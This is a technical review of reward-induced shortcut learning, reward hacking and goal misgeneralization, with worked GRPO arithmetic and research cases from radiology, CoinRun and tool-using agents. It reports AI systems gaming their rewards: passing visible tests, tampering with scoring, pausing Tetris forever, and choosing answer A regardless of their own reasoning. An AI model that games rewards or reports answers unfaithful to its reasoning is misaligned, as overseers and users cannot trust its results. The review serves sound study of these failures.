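# Reward-induced shortcut learning and the illusion of competence in medicine and autonomous control

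## Rewards, shortcuts and distribution shift

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. The model scores well on cases like those it trained on but fails when the correlation no longer holds. Training by reward, which is used for most current AI assistants and many experimental robots, can create such shortcuts or strengthen ones a model already had. Failures are most serious where a wrong output can injure someone, as in medicine or the control of vehicles and machines.

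Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on radiographs from a patient-care network in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

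Much of the higher figure reflected differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the same network had AUCs of only 0.805 and 0.733. A second network, which the researchers trained only to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because it detected a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture.

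The token suggests that a pneumonia network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether networks did so, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but a gap that large is not due to chance. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly reports that its models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals.

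### Training by reward

The networks in the X-ray case learned from labeled images, not from rewards. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for whatever the model produces, not a correct output to copy. It trains a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does or answers. For a language model, the policy π(y | x) is the probability of giving response y to prompt x, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward r(x, y). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out this notation for statisticians.

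Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop in three steps: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely, and repeat with the same questions. Suppose the question is the sum of all primes below 20, and the model writes eight attempts. A program extracts the final number from each and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, and the update makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

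Lambert writes that the algorithm raises the likelihood of behaviors "correlated with correct answers", which can include faulty reasoning. An attempt that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one that reaches it by adding the primes.

A reward of this sort, which depends only on the final answer or result, is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* scores each intermediate step, so it would penalize each of the canceling errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever an automatic check exists, but they do not show which step caused success or failure. Process rewards give more frequent guidance, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

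There is also the matter of where the score comes from. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people, at one remove. Developers first train a model to imitate good responses. They then show people pairs of responses and ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the choices, usually on the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

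P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Last, they train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, an automatic check such as comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this change as an attempt to prevent exploitation of the reward model, though it limits the method to tasks with answers that a program can easily check. Multiple-choice medical exams meet this condition because they have an answer key, but advice to a frightened patient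 does not.

### Shortcut features and causal features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, and it uses this definition to describe the X-ray failure and many others. Its toy example is a network that must tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the stars are bigger), or location. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Testing it on more pictures like the training ones would not have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the right answer on those pictures.

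Cases drawn from the same kind as the training data are *in-distribution*, and in-distribution performance is what most benchmarks measure. A *causal feature* is what makes an answer or action right and keeps doing so when conditions change, such as the outline of the star. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label or the reward in training without making anything right. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the distinction a compact form for a robot that picks up objects. Let u be the object's shape and position and v a background texture that happened to accompany it in training. A good policy chooses its action a so that

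P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

In words: once the object is known, the background should make no difference to what the robot does.

Shortcut learning usually shows up as failure at a new site, but a shortcut can also work across sites. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube, so many of the positive images show tubes. A network that detected tubes might do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

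### Three kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets later. The X-ray data contain three kinds.

The inputs may change because hospitals use different scanners and process images differently. Mount Sinai's own emergency department stored its portable X-rays with inverted colors.

The frequency of each outcome may change, and this can matter a great deal even when the model works exactly as before. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of the network trained only on NIH images to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. The network correctly cleared a similar share of patients without pneumonia, 24.7% at NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai. But only 1.5% of its alarms at NIH were correct, compared with 40.1% at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was far more common.

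The link between a feature and the outcome may also change. Signs that an image came from Mount Sinai were associated with a high rate of pneumonia in the joint training data, but they have no diagnostic value in Indiana.

Changing the link between a feature and the correct answer directly tests whether a model uses that feature as a shortcut. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself prove that a network relied on a shortcut, because a network that reads lungs properly may also lose accuracy on blurrier images. A *counterfactual test* gives stronger evidence. It changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should. The *robustness gap* is accuracy on standard cases minus accuracy on changed cases. A model shows an *illusion of competence* when its high in-distribution performance does not hold after a small or ordinary change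 in conditions.

### Shortcuts, reward hacking and misgeneralized goals

Shortcut learning concerns which feature a model uses, while in *reward hacking* a policy scores highly on its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms under that name, among them exploiting a learned reward model, passing the visible tests without solving the task, tampering with the scoring environment, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. It advises against combining them into a single rate.

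*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is correctly specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. It had kept its abilities but was pursuing a goal that had matched the intended one only under the training conditions.

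Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary breakdown in that the agent remains competent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent expertly followed that partner from one penalty to the next, which was worse than doing nothing, even though it could observe the penalties.

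The distinctions matter because the problems need different fixes. A better reward may cure reward hacking, but in CoinRun the reward was not the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Greater capability can even worsen the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a biased reward model, and points out that a better model of the world could make it plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

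In practice these failures overlap. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a robot arm trained to feed a patient using a reward learned from preferences. The reward model could not observe how much food was on the spoon. It gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, which is relevant to the task, and some weight to a joint angle and details of the arm's motion, which are not. The robot then brought the spoon neatly to the patient's mouth without making sure that any food stayed on it. The reward model had learned a shortcut, and the policy exploited it. To an onlooker, the arm appeared to be competently pursuing the wrong goal, but this does not quite meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the feedback during training to have been correct.

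Researchers also use the terms "shortcut learning" and "reward hacking" differently. One program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing, and Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, though it is a standard example of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead treats shortcut learning as a form of reward hacking that can develop into deception.

### Did the reward cause it?

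The phrase "illusion of competence", in this sense, comes from the ethics statement of *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, a paper on language models by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). The statement describes models that "perform well in-distribution but fail catastrophically under slight perturbations", and names healthcare and autonomous control as sectors where this poses significant risks. Chen and colleagues did not test models in either sector. Their experiments concern mathematics under altered rules, and the shortcut in their main test is the ordinary order of operations, which the models had already learned in pretraining.

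For every study of medicine, driving or robotics, we need to ask whether training on reward caused the shortcut or whether it was already there. A model can pick up a shortcut from the text it first trained on or from the demonstrations it imitated, and it can pass a flawed benchmark by using one. The term *reward-induced shortcut* covers only cases where training on reward created or strengthened the model's reliance on a shortcut. The definition includes "strengthened" because, according to Lambert, much of this training takes behaviors that work only occasionally in the starting model and makes them robust.

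Telling these apart requires a comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while its sibling R1-Zero, which was trained with heavy reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This is suggestive, but it covers only one model family and one set of tasks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead follows an agent during training. As the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, it also began to treat an irrelevant cue as a reason to search the web, and it carried this habit over to mathematics problems. It formed no such habit with a second tool, which it never learned to use well. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. It compares a model's GRPO training in a sound environment with its training in environments that had a flaw, either a hint in the data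 or a bias in the reward. In the flawed environments, the model learned to exploit the loophole and lost its ability to reason through the task. The sound run makes it possible to trace this difference to the flaw.

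## How training on reward comes to prefer a shortcut

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. If some rely on a shortcut and others on sound reasoning, the update favors whichever approach scored better on that question. During training, the shortcut can score better even when the reasoning is usually right.

### One update, step by step

GRPO first converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far an attempt's reward lies above or below the average of its group:

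Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises or lowers an attempt's probability more strongly the further its advantage is from zero.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Four rely on a shortcut, such as a phrase that appeared with the same answer throughout training, and all four are right. The other four reason through the problem, and three of them are right. Seven of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean reward μ is 0.875 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33.

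| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by shortcut, right | 1 | +0.38 | +1.51 |
| 3 by reasoning, right | 1 | +0.38 | +1.13 |
| 1 by reasoning, wrong | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The advantages total −1.51 for the reasoning route and +1.51 for the shortcut, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Each sound answer has the same positive advantage as a shortcut answer, but the one failure has a negative advantage larger than the three sound answers' advantages combined. Attempts that follow the same route depend on many of the same parameters, so the totals suggest that the model will use the shortcut more often.

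Now suppose the shortcut gives the right answer in only half of new cases, while reasoning is still right 75% of the time. A model that splits its attempts evenly between the two routes scores 87.5% on familiar cases and 62.5% on new ones. If training moves it entirely to the shortcut, it scores 100% and 50%. Training has then raised its score on familiar cases but lowered its score on new ones, where a model that always reasons would score 75%.

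Including such cases in the training data would have counteracted the shift toward the shortcut. On a question where the shortcut fails, only the three sound answers earn a reward, and the same arithmetic gives the shortcut route a total of −3.10. The two effects balance when the shortcut holds in about 67% of training questions. Above that, the update favors the shortcut, even though reasoning is right 75% of the time. This mismatch comes from dividing by σ. Without the division, the balance point would be exactly 75%.

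Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that σ also sets the strength of the whole update when answers are simply right or wrong. If k of G attempts are right, the update moves the model from the wrong attempts toward the right ones with a weight of

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The weight is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Once all eight attempts at a question use a shortcut and are right, training on that question no longer moves the model back toward reasoning.

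Even before reinforcement learning, models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) reports that this was true of 20% to 40% of correct answers from various models, as judged by another language model. In a simulation of training, accuracy rose while this share stayed at around 30%. Correct answers with flawed reasoning helped at first because they let weak models earn reward and improve quickly, but rewarding them later in training could keep the models reasoning unreliably.

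### Why the easiest feature wins

The example assumed that the model already used the shortcut in half of its attempts. Research on networks trained with labels helps explain why a model learns a shortcut early when several features predict success.

One reason is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with the simplest function that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature cut the network's AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while scrambling all 249 complex ones left it at 1.0.

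All the features in that test were equally predictive. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) shows that a network can prefer a shortcut even to a more predictive feature if the shortcut is more *available*, meaning easier for the network to extract and use. In an X-ray, a metal token in the corner is probably more available than a faint shadow in the lung.

*Gradient starvation* explains why a network may never learn the harder feature. A network learns from its errors, so once it has learned one feature, the examples that feature lets it classify correctly contribute little to further learning. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points on a plane. After the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, several standard regularizers and a different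 optimizer made no difference.

Unanimous groups produce a similar effect in GRPO. With labels, the learning signal fades as errors disappear, and with GRPO it fades as the attempts in a group come to earn the same reward. In both cases, a shortcut that always works in training can remove the signal needed to learn the harder feature. Chen and colleagues state conditions for this outcome in a theorem.

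Simplicity bias also affects language models. A model can often predict text from a memorized phrase, a template or a style. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a low training loss implies that the model has used the easiest of these. Training the model on more of the examples that a small trial model learned slowly improved its performance on held-out text.

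The bias depends partly on the network's activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports tests on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph. Changing the activation functions could steer learning toward either the digit or the photograph, but it did not eliminate shortcut learning.

More data helps only in some circumstances. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data. A complex feature takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only when it improves predictions enough to offset the extra length. More data can therefore rule out a crude shortcut that sometimes fails, but it can also make a complex, unreliable cue worth learning, in which case less data would have been safer. By the same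 logic, more data of the same kind will not lead a network to abandon a simple shortcut that never fails in training.

### Why exploration narrows

A policy trained on reward gets feedback only on what it tries, whereas a network trained on labels receives the right answer to every example, whatever it predicted. If the policy stops trying to reason, it gets no more feedback on whether reasoning works.

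Researchers track this narrowing through *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words or symbols. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models on mathematics and programming and found that entropy dropped sharply, then kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Rewarding a rare action spreads the policy's probability out, but in these runs the actions that earned high rewards were mostly ones the model was already likely to choose, and rewarding those concentrates the policy further.

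*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also traces the collapse in entropy mainly to words and symbols with a positive advantage. The models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely when the collapse was more severe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, but a model can also narrow its choice of whole solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how this happens. The usual objective rewards the total probability of being right, regardless of how the policy divides that probability among the correct solutions. A common correct solution appears more often in the sample, so it contributes more to the update and becomes more common. A rare one may not appear at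 all. If a model produces a solution 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples will include it. In a toy problem with three correct outputs, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the average effect. In its model of GRPO, all correct answers receive the same score, so their relative probabilities stay roughly constant, although random sampling can still make them drift. This disagreement matters less for shortcuts, because the shortcut and reasoning receive different scores. In the worked example, the average advantage is +0.38 for the shortcut and −0.38 for reasoning, so either analysis predicts a move toward the shortcut.

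Narrowing does no harm in itself if the remaining solution is sound, but it becomes dangerous when conditions change. Lochab and colleagues proved that if a change disables some of the correct solutions, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them keeps the most probability, in the worst case, on those that still work. A policy that has concentrated on a single shortcut may have no probability left on any working solution.

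### A label that triggers web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* shows a shortcut forming in an agent's choice of tools. The researchers let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, search the web or run Python code. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions that benefited from search and 500 mathematics problems that benefited from code. The reward depended only on the final answer. They added a made-up source label that looked like an entry in a web index to every factual question. The label was irrelevant to whether the question required a search.

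They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the label. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that it had not trained on, its search rate was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% with it. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the habit.

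In separate training runs, the researchers tried two other cues, a tag reading "REFERENCE" and an instruction about how to format the answer. The table gives results first without each cue, then with it. The mathematics problems used for training came from the DeepMath collection.

| Cue | Searches, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Searches, DeepMath | Accuracy, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
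| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Format instruction | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

The format instruction lowered accuracy, but needless searches cannot explain the whole loss. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points, while searches rose by only 9.5 points. On DeepMath, an agent trained without the instruction also lost 5.2 points of accuracy when given it.

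Two comparisons show that the searches are a reward-induced shortcut, learned by training with the label present. Before training, adding the label to GSM8K problems raised the model's search rate by 0.1 points. After training, it raised the rate by 39.2 points for the agent trained with the label and 1.4 points for an agent trained the same way without it.

The reverse experiment found almost no effect. The researchers attached code-like cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems and then tested whether these cues triggered needless Python calls on factual questions. Two of the three cues changed the rate of needless calls on familiar kinds of factual question by less than one point. The third raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in an agent trained without the cue.

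The researchers attribute this asymmetry to competence. The agent improved greatly on factual questions during training, but its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45% and 50%. To check whether the wording of the cues could explain the difference, they swapped the cues between the two kinds of question. Code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search-like cues on mathematics problems led to no meaningful increase in Python calls. A cue therefore has much more effect when its meaning suits the tool.

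The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation by changing how often the format instruction accompanied questions that called for search. At 80% or more, the instruction raised needless searches by 8 to 22 points. At 70% or less, the increase was never more than about 2 points. A threshold is plausible because a shortcut that fails often enough in training loses more reward than it gains, as in the worked example. But the researchers tested only this cue, and the threshold may differ for others.

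The researchers remedied this by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one, so two such calls canceled the reward for a right answer. With this penalty, the web-index label no longer affected searches on either set of mathematics problems, and accuracy with the label present rose to 92.8% on GSM8K and 55.2% on DeepMath. The test favored this remedy, because the judge treated any web search on a mathematics problem as unnecessary and so penalized exactly the behavior the researchers were measuring. The remedy would be harder to apply where experts disagree about what is necessary, as doctors often do about diagnostic tests.

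### Does competence make shortcuts likelier?

*Spurious Tool Use* suggests that agents may become more susceptible to shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. The evidence is thin because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained for 30 steps, with a single run for each condition. The claim about skill also rests on comparing two tools that differed in subject matter and cues as well as in how well the agent learned them. A better test would use one tool and one cue and vary only the agent's skill.

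The results also fit a narrower explanation, in which an agent's reliance on a cue depends on how much the agent gains from a tool during training. On factual questions, searching presumably earned the agent more reward as training went on, so updates strengthened searching along with whatever accompanied it, including the label. On mathematics problems, the agent made little progress, so there was less improvement for a cue to become linked to. If this explanation is right, an agent that was already skilled at the start might be fairly safe.

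*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports another experiment that partly supports this reading. The researchers turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models with GRPO. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on questions with the correct answer in random positions.

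Many models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the level of guessing, compared with 67% after training with shuffled answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly did not learn the shortcut. They could solve most of the problems anyway, so the shortcut added less reward, as in the worked example when all four reasoning attempts succeed. But ability before training does not reliably prevent shortcut learning. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% after training with shuffled answers.

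Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. According to a language model that checked the reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right solution but chose the wrong option on about 66% of test questions. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning. The reward had depended on the chosen letter and the format, so the model was not penalized when its reasoning and answer disagreed.

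The habit spread to other subjects and was hard to remove. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. These results come from a single prompt and the most susceptible model, but swapping the options shows that the model was responding to position rather than preferring violence.

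Researchers cannot detect such a loss from a rising reward. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, the models that lost their reasoning ability in flawed environments were by then earning more reward than the models trained in the sound environment.

### CoinRun and learned goals

Mishra and colleagues describe their setup as a language-model version of CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated goal misgeneralization with that agent, argue that such a failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training and then diverge from it. The agent is especially likely to learn the other goal if that goal is simpler or offers more frequent signs of progress.

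Further tests examined what the agent's two networks had learned. These were the policy and the *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps train the policy. The critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got there. The two networks had learned different shortcuts from the same reward, and neither was based on the coin.

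An agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the intended one only imperfectly. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each requiring a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

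Success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training did not seek out the randomly placed coin but still collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

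More varied training helps, but how much variation an agent needs depends on the task. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the rewards over quite a large area before their agent stopped using location as a substitute for the reward.

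The choice of training levels also affects whether agents learn a shortcut. In the grid-world games of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained to maximize their average reward on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Agents did better when training concentrated on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the highest reward possible. A rare level where the shortcut fails has little effect on the average but produces high regret. Even this method did not always find the ideal policy.

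Earlier training can also determine which goal an agent learns later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape usually influenced them more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it is hard to predict which feature will influence an agent more.

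Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their color, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new target's other feature. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing.

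## The causal and information-theoretic account, and its test

Chen and colleagues try to explain in general terms when outcome rewards will make a model rely on a shortcut. They call the result *reward-induced manifold collapse*, in which training compresses the model's internal representation of a problem until it keeps the shortcut and loses the information needed for reasoning. They offer three theorems and an experiment in which models solve mathematics problems under altered rules. The theorems assume much of what they conclude. The experiment found a large advantage for process rewards but cannot show whether outcome rewards caused the shortcut.

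### Features, screening and compression

The account starts from a model of how problems arise. Each input X combines three hidden ingredients:

X = g(C, S, ε)

C is the causal feature, here the logical structure that leads to the right answer. S is the shortcut feature, such as a variable name or sentence length, and ε is irrelevant noise.

The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues assume that in training

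R ⊥ C | S,

which means that, for anyone who already knows S, learning C gives no further information about the reward. They call this *screening*. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that could find the end of the level gained nothing in training by also looking for the coin. In new conditions, S loses its predictive power and C keeps it.

They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal rule. They define a feature's *optimization complexity* as the smallest number of examples from which a given type of model can learn it to a given accuracy, starting from random parameters and using the best possible learning-rate schedule. Research on networks trained with labels often supports this assumption. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites the language model BERT, which used cues such as shared words to judge whether one sentence implied another. But Chen and colleagues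 acknowledge that some shortcuts are hard to learn and some causal rules are simple, and that their predictions weaken in those cases.

To connect ease of learning with what a model retains, they use the *information bottleneck*, a formula for the trade-off between keeping useful information and discarding the rest. Let Z be the model's internal representation of the input. The *mutual information* I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits. Training is then supposed to act as if it minimized

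−I(Z; R) + β I(X; Z).

The first term favors representations that predict the reward, and the second penalizes those that retain a lot of the input. Chen and colleagues present this as an analogy, since nobody trains language models on this formula directly.

Suppose the shortcut takes 1 bit to represent, the causal feature takes 5 bits, and either one supplies 1 bit of information about the reward. With β = 0.1, the shortcut scores −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and the causal feature scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Training favors the lower score, so the model keeps the shortcut. If new training data reduced the shortcut's information about the reward to 0.4 bits, its score would rise to −0.3 and training would favor the causal feature.

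Chen and colleagues define R as whether the model's own answer is correct, so a model that is always correct always receives a reward of 1. Because its reward never varies, I(Z; R) is zero, as it is for a model that is always wrong. The argument makes more sense if R stands for the correct answer itself.

### Theorem 1: a shortcut solution exists

According to the first theorem, the two assumptions allow a representation Z* that depends almost entirely on the shortcut and still earns nearly full reward in training. For this representation,

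I(Z*; C | S) = 0,

so Z* contains no information about C beyond what S already gives.

This equation follows from the description of Z*. If a model computes Z* from S alone, Z* cannot contain anything about C that S lacks, regardless of the reward or how the model learned. The screening assumption adds only that such a representation would earn reward. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut solution exists, but not that training will find it. The proof relies on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn for that further claim, and does not analyze how the updates change the model.

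Screening alone cannot determine which feature an agent learns, because it can hold in both directions. In CoinRun, an agent that could find the coin gained nothing by also looking for the end of the level, and vice versa. The result then depends on which feature is easier to learn. The definition measures ease of learning from random parameters, but reward training of a language model starts after pretraining, when some kinds of reasoning may already be easy for the model.

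Real shortcuts also sometimes fail, which weakens screening. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) reports that image classifiers recovered some ability to generalize when the shortcut worked in only 80% to 90% of cases, although learning it still did lasting damage.

Outcome rewards can also select sound reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyzed a task in which a model receives a jumbled list of links forming two separate chains and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the end of that chain, and its reward depends only on the final answer. They proved that a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training examples start near the end. If every example starts far from the end, the model learns almost nothing, even if training time grows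 exponentially with the chain's length.

They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome rewards on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%.

These results do not refute Theorem 1, because the chain task has no easy shortcut. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no model of fixed depth can reliably solve long chains in a single step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on shortcuts in information-theoretic terms. Outcome rewards favor written thoughts that contain information about whether each step is valid when predicting the outcome requires tracking it, but the thoughts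 need not contain this information when the input alone predicts the outcome.

### Theorem 2: more of the same data does not help

Chen and colleagues group all possible questions into classes that require the same reasoning. They define *semantic coverage*, η, as the share of these classes in which the shortcut from the training data still works. The error on new cases then has a lower bound:

error ≥ (1 − η) × δ

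Here δ is the smallest average loss that the shortcut could cause in the remaining classes. Suppose a shortcut works for 800 of 1,000 equally common classes of problem, so η is 0.8, and a model following it is wrong at least half the time on the other 200, so δ is 0.5. The overall error is then at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A million more examples of the 800 familiar classes would not change this bound, because it does not depend on the number of examples.

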